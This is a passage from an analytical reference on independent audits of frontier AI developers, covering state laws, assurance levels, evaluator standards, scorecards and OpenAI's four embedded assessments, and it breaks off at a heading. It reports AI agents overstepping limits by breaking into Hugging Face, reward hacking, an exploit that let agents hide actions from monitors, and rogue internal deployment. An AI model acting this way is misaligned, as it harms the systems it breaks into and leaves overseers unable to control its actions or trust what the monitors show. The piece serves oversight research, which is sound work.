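| Penalty | Developer pays up to $1 million, then $3 million | Auditor can lose its registration | Developer pays up to $1 million, then $3 million for breaking the Act | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
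| Protection for staff who report problems | The developer's safety staff | The auditor's staff | None in the Act | Staff who report breaches of the AI Act |

### Protection for staff who report problems

Illinois protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the Act to state or federal authorities, to a manager, or to a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter.

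The outside auditor isn't on the list of people staff may report to. An engineer who told the auditor that one team had switched off its monitors would need protection from some other law or from the audit contract. This is a serious gap, since one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed says the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Adding the auditor to the list would be a simple fix.

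AB 1405 protects the auditor's employees, while California's 2025 frontier AI law protects safety staff at developers. If a manager at an audit firm deleted an unfavourable finding to please a client, an analyst could report this to the state. Outsiders would otherwise have little chance of learning about it, because even the developer might never have seen the finding.

### What a compliance audit would prove

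A good Illinois audit could show that a developer ran the tests it promised, applied its safeguards and followed its own procedure for approving releases. This would be useful because OpenAI's four outside assessments apparently don't cover it.

An audit can be genuine even if the policy it checks is weak. Suppose one developer promises to monitor 10% of its agents' sessions and does so, while another promises to monitor all of them and monitors 95%. An honest auditor would report that the first complied fully and the second failed, although the second is much better protected. Illinois penalises developers that break their own frameworks, so the second could also have to pay a penalty, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

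Illinois limits this problem a little by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change to a framework within 30 days. The framework must also cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds and the dangers of internal use. The Act doesn't set the thresholds or an acceptable level of risk.

The audit could be more demanding because the auditor must report on compliance with the whole section of the Act that contains the audit duty, and that section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A thorough auditor could conclude that it has to test some of the developer's safety claims, while a less ambitious one could just check that the right documents exist. Both might report that the developer had "substantially complied", so readers will need to look at the description of methods and evidence that the Act requires in every report to see what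 the auditor checked.

An earlier draft of California's SB 813 defined an audit as a check on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety and reliability. The final version covers a company's internal controls instead. Controls are easier to audit than safety because an auditor can compare them with a written procedure, while experts still disagree about which test results would show that a frontier model is safe.

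Dario Amodei wants a law requiring qualified third parties to test the safety of frontier models and keeping models that fail from the public. He makes the case in a June 2026 essay, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). He compares this with aircraft regulation, but the comparison is limited because aviation regulators can draw on decades of accidents and agreed engineering tests. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would give evaluators its most capable models and let them publish criticism of the developer's conduct. These terms are better than those in Illinois and those Anthropic described in October for firms new to working with it.

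### Incumbents and box-ticking

Accreditation can benefit existing auditors by making it harder for others to enter the market. BABL AI, which already sells AI audits, supported an early version of AB 1405 (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*), though its support doesn't make the law bad. The final law also favours accountants. Licensed accounting firms that follow their profession's rules automatically satisfy AB 1405's independence standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

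Evidence from financial auditing supports part of this objection. The accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors left the US market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but that these firms had done worse work than the ones that stayed. In AI, a similar loss would do more damage because some of the best reviewers are small. Tiers and special endorsements would help, and so would letting small groups work as subcontractors or form consortia, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

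Box-ticking is probably the more serious danger. Once a standard lists the required tests, an auditor can run only those and avoid blame for anything they miss. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and would let auditors choose their methods and change the scope of an audit when they find something unexpected. This flexibility makes audits harder to compare and gives a lenient auditor more room to avoid awkward questions.

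Accreditors could judge reviewers mainly on their conduct: whether they kept their test logs, disclosed conflicts of interest, reported failed runs and explained what they could not examine. An inspector can check these things even when experts disagree about the right tests, and standards for conduct are less likely to go out of date with the next model.

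## Objective indicators and how to combine them

An accreditor's inspectors could open a reviewer's files, but most people have to judge a review from published documents. Several organisations have produced tools to help. Some rate the depth of a review, others set conditions for a credible one, and company scorecards grade developers' overall conduct.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, called AALs, rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

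| Level | Time and access | What the auditor assumes | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts to several versions, and a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
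| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, test logs, decision records and staff interviews | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Negligence, cherry-picked tests, gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full model access and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
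| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Well-studied cryptography is sound | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research.

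Higher levels also rule out more of the scope errors described earlier. An auditor may examine a company's flagship product and miss a riskier internal tool, or a company may relax a filter after the audit. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat helps with them during a long automated task. A company may also protect its public interface but leave the model's weights easy to steal. An AAL-1 audit rules out only some of these errors. At AAL-2, auditors check that the version they examined is the one customers use.

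A level describes how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves, whether or not it favors the company. For example, an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Each level combines several conditions that don't always occur together. For example, the Hugging Face investigators had only six days at OpenAI, much less time than AAL-1 calls for, but they received detailed records of an incident, which the scheme lists under AAL-2. The definitions also don't specify who controls the published text, which Brundage and colleagues treat separately, so someone who knows only the level can't tell whether the auditor could have published a bad result.

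### AEF-1 and the Forum's five conditions

AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, addresses that gap more directly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives the standard's full title as "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations" and dates version 1 to 4 December 2025. As Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues explain in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), it requires the following:

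- Technical access, which means at least the freedom to send the model any prompts, and ideally access to its internals.
- Enough computing power to explore and repeat tests.
- Enough time for a thorough assessment.
- Control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

The standard also covers transparency about methods. It sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation, so it can't distinguish an adequate review from an excellent one. Adan and colleagues add that it assumes the evaluator already has enough access and doesn't address whether the evaluator could keep it. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and the roles that the ten members of an international network of AI safety institutes played in three joint exercises. Evaluators who designed the tests but depended on someone else's infrastructure never had more than partial independence.

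Much richer evaluators can have a similar problem. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, but that developers have given it access and tokens, which let it use their models for free. Adan and colleagues classify such credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them.

METR, Transluce and SecureBio are among the early adopters of AEF-1. METR used the standard for a report on risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies gave METR more access and editorial independence than in earlier reviews. This is encouraging, but METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR staff helped to write the standard. Adoption by a reviewer that did not help to write AEF-1 would be better evidence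 that others can use it.

The Forum's public letter of 18 September 2026 asks for more than AEF-1, but only for evaluators who work inside a developer. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. This condition contains the rule on other commercial business that Accenture seems to fail.
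2. A developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process on listed grounds such as security and privacy.
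4. Developers should not retaliate over unflattering findings. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would survive a bad report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own senior risk assessors, except to customers' and other third parties' sensitive data, and should be able to talk to staff one-to-one.

The second condition is unusual, and it is valuable because a report that records disagreement shows readers which conclusions are shaky. But the letter doesn't define "meaningfully independent" or "significant" business, so a developer and its critics could both claim to apply its conditions. It also sets no minimum duration, says little about the quality of the tests, and doesn't require a developer to act on a bad result. The Forum acknowledges that its list isn't comprehensive and that embedded evaluation can't meet every need for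 oversight.

### Company scorecards

A scorecard covers a whole company and can show whether outside review is routine or rare there. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read evidence collected up to 3 June and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they knew. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores.

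Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The index gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The other companies' grades suggest that the institute rounds down, which would make the C correct. Readers should use the domain grades and comments, and ignore small differences between overall grades.

Two of the indicators are whether outsiders test models before release and whether outside experts check the developer's own evaluations. The institute found that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

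The institute can't verify what companies report, so it has to assume official documents are truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that only five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey. The institute admits it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company could therefore get a low grade despite good private procedures, or a fairly high grade for good documents despite poor practice.

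Other scorecards are narrower. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026, while the AI Lab Watch site has not changed since September 2025. None of these scorecards shows whether a particular review was genuine, because a developer with a poor overall record may still have commissioned one excellent review, or the reverse.

### Twelve indicators that an outsider can check

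The table below is this reference's own synthesis of these yardsticks and the checks in earlier sections, and no standards body has adopted it. It is meant for judging one claim at a time, because a review can be strong on one claim and weak on another.

| Indicator | Public source | Strong | Partial | Weak | How a developer could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | System card; reviewer's report | Names the version, the setting and a result that would refute it | Specific, but with no refuting result | "Externally tested for safety" | Submit only a narrow claim that is sure to pass |
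| Selection | Both sides' announcements | A third party chose the reviewer | The developer chose, and named everyone it approached | The developer chose and named no others | Fund the body that does the choosing |
| Payment | Reviewer's funding page | No money from the developer, or money from a pooled fund | A fixed fee | A fee that depends on the result | Replace the fee with a donation or free computing |
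| Other business | Company announcements; press reports | None | Small ties that both sides disclose | A large contract, joint business or shareholding | Promise the business for after the review |
| Access | Reviewer's account of what it saw | Everything that the claim requires | Most of it, with the gaps listed | Too little to detect a failure | Grant broad access but keep key records elsewhere |
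| Time | Dates and team size in the report | Enough for the reviewer's full plan | Short, and the reviewer narrowed the conclusion | A few days for a broad conclusion | Start the clock before the material arrives |
| Methods | Methods section or appendix | Gives the number of tasks and runs, the elicitation and a threshold set beforehand | Gives some of these | Gives only a score | Train the model on similar tests |
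| Publication rights | Note on independence; contract excerpts | The reviewer can publish bad findings, and the developer can cut only listed secrets | The developer can cut more, but the reviewer can say what is missing | The developer can suppress a bad finding without readers knowing | Define "confidential" to include the findings |
| Disclosed limits | Report, compared with the developer's summary | Both give the important exclusions and cuts | Only the report gives them | Neither gives them | Hide the main limit in a long list |
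| Dissent | Internal reviews; appendices; staff statements | A published objection with an answer | A mention that some people disagreed | No sign of dissent, or credible reports of retaliation | Publish a trivial disagreement |
| Effect on decisions | Release notes; change logs | A bad result delayed or changed a release | The developer changed a safeguard or report afterwards | The review came too late, or the developer ignored it | Call an ordinary delay a safety decision |
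| Later back-checks | A second reviewer's report | Another team repeated a sample of the tests | Another team read the evidence | Nobody checked | Choose a friendly second team |

Some rows need a judgement about the particular claim, as the earlier discussion of access showed. For the first row, ISED suggests asking whether the test represents a typical user, an expert or somebody with bad intentions. A model can be safe with a typical user but dangerous with a malicious one. For chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives a much more detailed list of what the methods section should contain.

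The last two rows depend on events after the review. If a report came out last week, nobody has had time for a back-check, so a rater should mark that row "too early" instead of "weak". The same applies to the review's effect on a decision if the developer hasn't made that decision yet.

### Why the scores should not simply be added

If the indicators are combined by adding two points for strong, one for partial and none for weak, a high score on one can offset a low score on another. This happens in the company scorecard. Anthropic received a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling extremely capable AI, and a B+ for information sharing, so better disclosure offsets worse plans in its average. That may be acceptable in a general picture of a company, but it can badly mislead someone judging whether a review would have exposed a false claim.

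Consider two invented reviews of the claim that a developer's monitors would catch an agent trying to switch them off.

| Indicator | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 2 | 2 |
| Selection | 1 | 1 |
| Payment | 2 | 1 |
| Other business | 2 | 2 |
| Access | 2 | 1 |
| Time | 2 | 1 |
| Methods | 2 | 2 |
| Publication rights | 0 | 2 |
| Disclosed limits | 1 | 2 |
| Dissent | 0 | 1 |
| Effect on decisions | 1 | 1 |
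| Later back-checks | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **16** | **16** |

Review A had an unpaid reviewer with excellent access and plenty of time, but the developer could quietly suppress a bad finding. Review B's reviewer was paid and had less time and some gaps in access, but was free to publish failures.

In the earlier formula, d is the chance that the reviewer finds a real failure and q is the chance that the finding gets out. Suppose d is 0.9 and q is 0.1 for Review A, while d is 0.6 and q is 0.9 for Review B. A false claim would then pass Review A 91% of the time and Review B 46% of the time. If, as before, a true claim passes 95% of the time and the reader starts 70% confident, a favourable verdict raises that confidence to about 71% for Review A and about 83% for Review B. Even if Review A's tests were perfect, its verdict would still raise the reader's confidence only to about 71%.

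These numbers are guesses, but the general point doesn't depend on them. Because d and q multiply, a value near zero for either one ruins the result, and extra points elsewhere can't repair it. Three indicators should therefore be necessary conditions:

- The claim must be one that some finding could refute.
- The reviewer must have had access to material in which a failure would show.
- The reviewer must have had the right to publish adverse findings, or at least to tell readers that the developer had removed something important.

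If any of these is weak, a favourable verdict gives little or no support to the claim, whatever the total. Criticism in the same report can still be good evidence.

Payment that depends on the result should greatly lower the reader's estimate that the review is genuine, but it shouldn't end the assessment. It doesn't belong on this list because a reviewer with a strong reputation might still report a failure and lose the fee.

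If a review meets the three conditions, the reader can use all the indicators to estimate d and q. Access, time and methods mainly affect d, while publication rights and disclosed limits mainly affect q. Selection, payment and other business can lower both. These three overlap, so a points system would penalise a reviewer three times if the developer had picked and paid its own business partner. Dissent, effects on decisions and back-checks help correct the first estimate. For example, if a second team finds failures that the first missed, d was probably lower than it seemed.

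A range reflects the reader's uncertainty better than a single number does. For Review B, a reader might put d between 0.5 and 0.7 and q between 0.8 and 1. A false claim would then pass between 30% and 60% of the time, and a favourable verdict would leave the reader between about 79% and 88% confident in the claim. Someone who disagrees can say which estimate seems wrong and why, which is harder to do with a total of 16 out of 24.

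### How developers could game the indicators

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If customers or regulators rewarded developers for high scores on these indicators, developers would start with the easiest ones. Writing a precise claim or a long list of limitations is much easier than letting an outsider search internal records and publish what they find. A developer could therefore improve its score considerably without making its reviews any more likely to expose a failure.

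The last column of the table gives examples. The narrow claim is probably the hardest to spot, because everything in such a review can be excellent. A developer might submit its best-monitored coding tool for months of scrutiny and never mention the research agents that run without monitoring. Raters can catch this by checking which dangers the review left out, as described earlier.

Useful indicators cover a company's record as well as its promises. The Future of Life Institute grades the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy separately from how the company has treated people who speak up. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the experts marked the company down for "actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement". A rater who had read only the policy would have missed this. A contract that lets reviewers publish bad findings is also better evidence if a reviewer has published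 some.

**Evaluator independence.** A developer could appear very open to scrutiny by commissioning many short tests from friendly firms. In 2026, the institute began asking companies about each evaluator's financial and governance ties and commercial dependence, so that it could judge independence separately from the amount of testing. This is a good change, though the companies still supply the answers.

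**Two raters.** Terms like "enough time" and "important exclusions" leave room for judgement, and a rater who likes the developer may be generous. Two people should score the review separately, give a quotation or document for each score, and publish their agreement before they discuss the differences. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

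Suppose that each rater gives six strong, three partial and three weak scores, and that they agree on nine of the twelve indicators. Observed agreement is 75% and agreement expected by chance is 37.5%, so kappa is 0.6. With only twelve indicators, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1, so the list of indicators they disagreed on is more useful than the statistic.

Existing schemes rarely report how much their raters agreed. Adan and colleagues settled their classifications by consensus and did not calculate agreement. The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that everyone chose C or that half chose B and half D.

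If nobody has published who paid for a review, a rater should record "not disclosed" as a separate value rather than assume that the developer paid. Similarly, Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya's institute ran the models in a joint test of AI agents, but they don't conclude that it was unable to. On the expert panel for the company scorecard, some members found too little evidence to assess how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation.

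But a developer shouldn't get a better result by staying silent than by honestly answering "no". Raters who use points can report the lowest and highest possible totals. A review with 12 points on nine indicators and three more undisclosed could total anywhere from 12 to 18. If the developer doesn't disclose whether the review meets one of the three necessary conditions, readers can't yet rely on a favourable verdict, which gives the developer a reason to publish the missing fact.

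Changing the indicators regularly would make them harder to game, but would also make it harder to see whether a developer had improved. The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators largely stable for this reason. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the twelve headings and vary the follow-up questions, for example by asking for the date the reviewer received a particular dataset.

### Whether good scores predict fewer failures

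Nobody appears to have published a test of whether any of these schemes predicts later failures, and the twelve indicators above are untested too. The assurance levels are a proposal, AEF-1 is about a year old, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't report having compared its grades with later incidents. The problem is wider than frontier AI. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) observes that few resources for evaluating AI systems come with evidence that they are usable or effective in practice.

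In one informal comparison from the summer of 2026, a written comment in the company scorecard was more useful than the grade. The scorecard, published in early July, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, and within days OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't refute the scorecard, which grades practices and gave OpenAI only a C+ in that domain. In the comment, the institute warned that the period of internal use had gone largely unassessed, because OpenAI had told it that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

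To test the indicators properly, researchers would score many reviews when they came out, wait a year or two, and count how many of the approved claims had turned out false. Suppose 10% of the claims that passed high-scoring reviews later proved false, and 30% for low-scoring ones. Researchers would need about 60 reviews of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and there aren't yet that many comparable reviews of frontier models.

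The count could also be misleading, because failures are more likely to be discovered at companies that let outsiders look for them. Good reviews might then seem to predict more failures. Researchers could reduce this bias by counting only failures that would probably become public anyway, such as attacks that the victims report.

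## Worked example: four outside assessments at OpenAI

OpenAI announced four outside assessments on 16 November 2026, and none of the evaluators has published a report yet. The assessments are a good case for trying the indicators because a reader can judge their terms now, without being swayed by the results, and check that judgment later.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators what thezvi summarises as employee-level access. Amodei also said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day, promising "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

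"Employee-like" is vague, since a new recruit and a head of research see very different things. In October, METR proposed a more exact version, quoted by Mother Jones, in which outside experts would ideally be able to use the company's code and systems about as freely as an employee who works on similar questions. A reader can check whether a review met this standard by asking what an OpenAI researcher working on the same problem could open, and whether the evaluator could open it too.

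OpenAI hasn't met that standard so far. Transluce says its access falls short of an employee's, and OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo's team may talk to. OpenAI presents the four assessments as a first phase and part of its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi points out that OpenAI doesn't mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge, and worries that the company is backing away from it. Starting with a pilot is reasonable, but OpenAI has given no date by which any evaluator will have the access Altman promised.

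### The terms

The table lists the main terms. "Not stated" means that the term appears in neither OpenAI's description, as thezvi quotes it, nor the press coverage. The evaluator may still disclose it later.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards notice? | What misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run did its tests and monitors miss? | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | What can the inside of a model reveal while it is in training? |
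| Team and time | Six people for four months | Not stated | Six weeks from early December; team size not stated | Not stated |
| Models and records | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions, flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests; many transcripts; safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
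| Access to staff | People whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Not stated | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Works with OpenAI's researchers; limits not stated |
| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may request cuts to confidential material | Not stated | One report; OpenAI may request cuts to non-public material | Will publish findings as the work progresses; terms not stated |
| Left out | Claims, models and periods that the two sides haven't agreed on | Other training runs | Results on internal-only models, which the public won't see | Not stated |

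In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the task properly, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to do.

METR may set its own priorities within the training run and decide which searches and experiments to try next. But OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, but haven't settled its scope.

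Transluce has published the clearest terms. It can ask for more access during the six weeks. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce must take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI first, and can then escalate it to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, it can raise the matter with the committee directly, which helps it get past a reluctant manager. The committee will also receive the full report, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance, so nobody independent of the organisation makes the final decision.

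OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and "responsible disclosure periods" before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's September principles already included time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers often allow this delay, and it is sensible when a report describes a working attack. But the public may then first hear of a flaw when OpenAI says it has fixed it.

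### Can OpenAI withhold unfavourable evidence?

Mother Jones writes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and mentions no limit on that right. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists the same three grounds but adds that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it could be unfavourable.

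Apollo's own terms, which thezvi quotes, similarly limit what OpenAI can cut from the published reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

So OpenAI can withhold or cut unfavourable evidence if it has another reason to do so, and it will often have one. Suppose Apollo finds that a set of training tasks regularly rewarded deceptive answers. The promise would stop OpenAI from removing that finding just because it is embarrassing. But OpenAI could still ask Apollo to remove the tasks and the scoring method because they are valuable intellectual property, even though they are the best evidence that the training went wrong.

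Apollo's right to explain the cuts is therefore more valuable than the promise about motives, which outsiders can hardly check. In this example, Apollo could still state its conclusion and tell readers that OpenAI had removed the supporting data.

Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company block publication of any fact that Apollo can learn only from employees.

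### Scoring the four agreements

Seven of the twelve indicators already apply. The scores below are provisional.

| Indicator | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Partial: four specific claims, but OpenAI hasn't named the models or periods | Partial: a specific question about one run | Partial: a specific question about a set of tests | Weak: no claim to refute |
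| Selection | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Payment | Not stated | Strong, under METR's general rule against payment | Strong: unpaid, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Not stated |
| Other business | Partial: earlier joint research with OpenAI | Strong: none reported | Not stated | Weak: OpenAI reportedly tried to buy it |
| Access | Partial | Partial | Partial | Not stated in any detail |
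| Time | Strong | Not stated | Partial: short, with a longer follow-up planned | Not stated |
| Publication rights | Partial | Not stated | Partial for released models, weak for internal-only ones | Not stated |

All four assessments score "weak" on selection because OpenAI chose the assessors and hasn't said whom else it approached. This is less worrying than usual because METR and Apollo have both published findings unfavorable to OpenAI. Scoring the other five indicators (methods, disclosed limits, dissent, effect on decisions and back-checks) requires the reports.

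The three necessary conditions separate the agreements more clearly than the individual scores do. Apollo has claims that a finding could refute, relevant records and the right to tell readers about important cuts, so its assessment could be genuine, but that depends largely on which records it receives. The records OpenAI lists include "flagged behaviors", meaning conduct that its monitors noticed, and these can't reveal an attempt that the monitors missed. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the repairs. To support the claim that no model attempted subversion, Apollo would need a random sample of sessions that no monitor had flagged.

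Transluce also meets the three conditions, but only for released models. If it found that OpenAI's tests work well on those models but miss deception in the internal-only one, it could tell the board's committee but couldn't publish the result. The public might read a favourable report, perhaps with a general warning that the restrictions had affected its conclusions.

A reader who ignores this restriction will overrate a favourable report, as a rough calculation with guessed figures shows. Suppose Transluce would find 70% of serious gaps in the tests, and 90% of its findings about released models would reach the public. A false claim about those models would then pass 37% of the time. If, as before, a true claim passes 95% of the time and the reader starts out 70% confident, a favourable report would raise that confidence to about 86%. The same report would do less to support the broader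 claim that OpenAI's tests work on all its models. If 40% of serious gaps show up only in internal models, and only one in ten findings about those gaps reaches the public in any form, confidence in the broader claim rises only to about 79%.

METR's assessment could be the most informative of the four because it directly examines what OpenAI's monitors missed. But it isn't stated whether METR can publish unfavorable findings, so for now readers can't rely on favorable ones. The terms of METR's earlier work for OpenAI varied too much to be a guide. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's whole post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the summer pilot with Redwood, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo and Transluce have since obtained better terms than METR had in either case, which suggests that evaluators' position has improved somewhat.

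Goodfire's assessment fails the first condition. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience, and they will use the results to improve its models. thezvi thinks this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", which seems fair given the published terms. If Goodfire helps OpenAI find faults, OpenAI may well build safer models, but Goodfire's involvement doesn't support any particular safety claim.

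### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR, in the story Boise State Public Radio carried, that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of them seem really able to talk to employees. She also objected that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging tool OpenAI's staff use to discuss their work.

Access to Slack matters more for Apollo's questions than for Transluce's. Transluce can judge whether a test for deception is any good largely by reading and running it. But Apollo wants to know what happened during training and internal use, and an engineer may have mentioned something alarming to a colleague on Slack without filing a report. Slack also contains personal messages and secrets unrelated to safety, so OpenAI has good reasons not to open all of it. It could let an assessor choose search terms and watch an employee run the searches,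 which would protect most of the private material.

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October object to the structure as a whole. By thezvi's account, they see the programme as a retreat from Altman's commitment and think its terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. Mikita Balesni recalls watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. Altman had already promised the access publicly, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", and nobody had a good answer.

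Balesni and his colleagues are in dispute with OpenAI, so their view of its motives deserves some caution. Reuters had separately reported difficult talks over the terms, which makes his account of the negotiations more credible. But "easy to hide" goes too far in Transluce's case, because OpenAI would have to either refuse a request that Transluce can publicise or cut a passage that the board's committee will read in full. It could still keep a problem out of public view if the problem affected only an internal model.

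Mother Jones complains that OpenAI was able to dictate different terms to each assessor. Some differences make sense, because a team that studies test design doesn't need the same records as one that studies a training run. It is harder to see why the right to publish should depend on the topic. Common publication terms would make the four reports much easier to compare.

OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. Spokesperson Gaby Raila said the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, wrote that assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

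OpenAI had proposals to work from, although no official body has set a standard for embedded work. The AI Evaluator Forum had published its five conditions two months earlier, and OpenAI could have adopted them or explained which ones it rejected and why. OpenAI's promise of deeper access is credible for Transluce, since the two intend to run a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. That assessment should cover more models and how test results affect release decisions. For the other three assessors, the promise has no date or terms.

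### A comparison: METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 shows what a single evaluator could obtain from several companies at once without embedding anyone. It examined the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents start running inside a company without its permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR assessed only the period from 16 February to 16 March.

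The report does well on several indicators. METR doesn't accept payment for risk assessments. It named the companies and gave the dates, so readers can tell when the findings may be out of date. It also stated that, except where the text notes otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the work was broad and deep enough for METR to put a bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. That is METR's view of its own work, in a report to its supporters, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

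Publication rights were a weak point. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a third-party summary, companies could redact specific claims and leave the exercise at any time without public notice. All four companies in the report stayed, but METR had to write it knowing that any of them could withdraw if they disliked the draft. Readers also can't tell whether a fifth company began the exercise and withdrew.

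URIBurner also reports that all four companies confirmed the models they shared represented the best they had internally at the time. METR's conclusions depend heavily on this being true, because a company with a much stronger secret model would face a different risk. An outside evaluator without access to a company's computing records would have had trouble checking the company's claim.

A favourable finding in the Frontier Risk Report deserves moderate weight. The report covers four companies, so readers can compare OpenAI's practices with the others', which the November assessments don't allow. METR also thinks regular assessments of a whole company are more promising than tests of one model at its launch. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it asked OpenAI to update its answers to part of the questionnaire. Repeating questions makes it harder for a company to let a safeguard lapse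 unnoticed. The assessments at OpenAI go much deeper into particular questions, and Apollo's four months should let it check some things that METR could only ask about.

### What Anthropic's evaluators have

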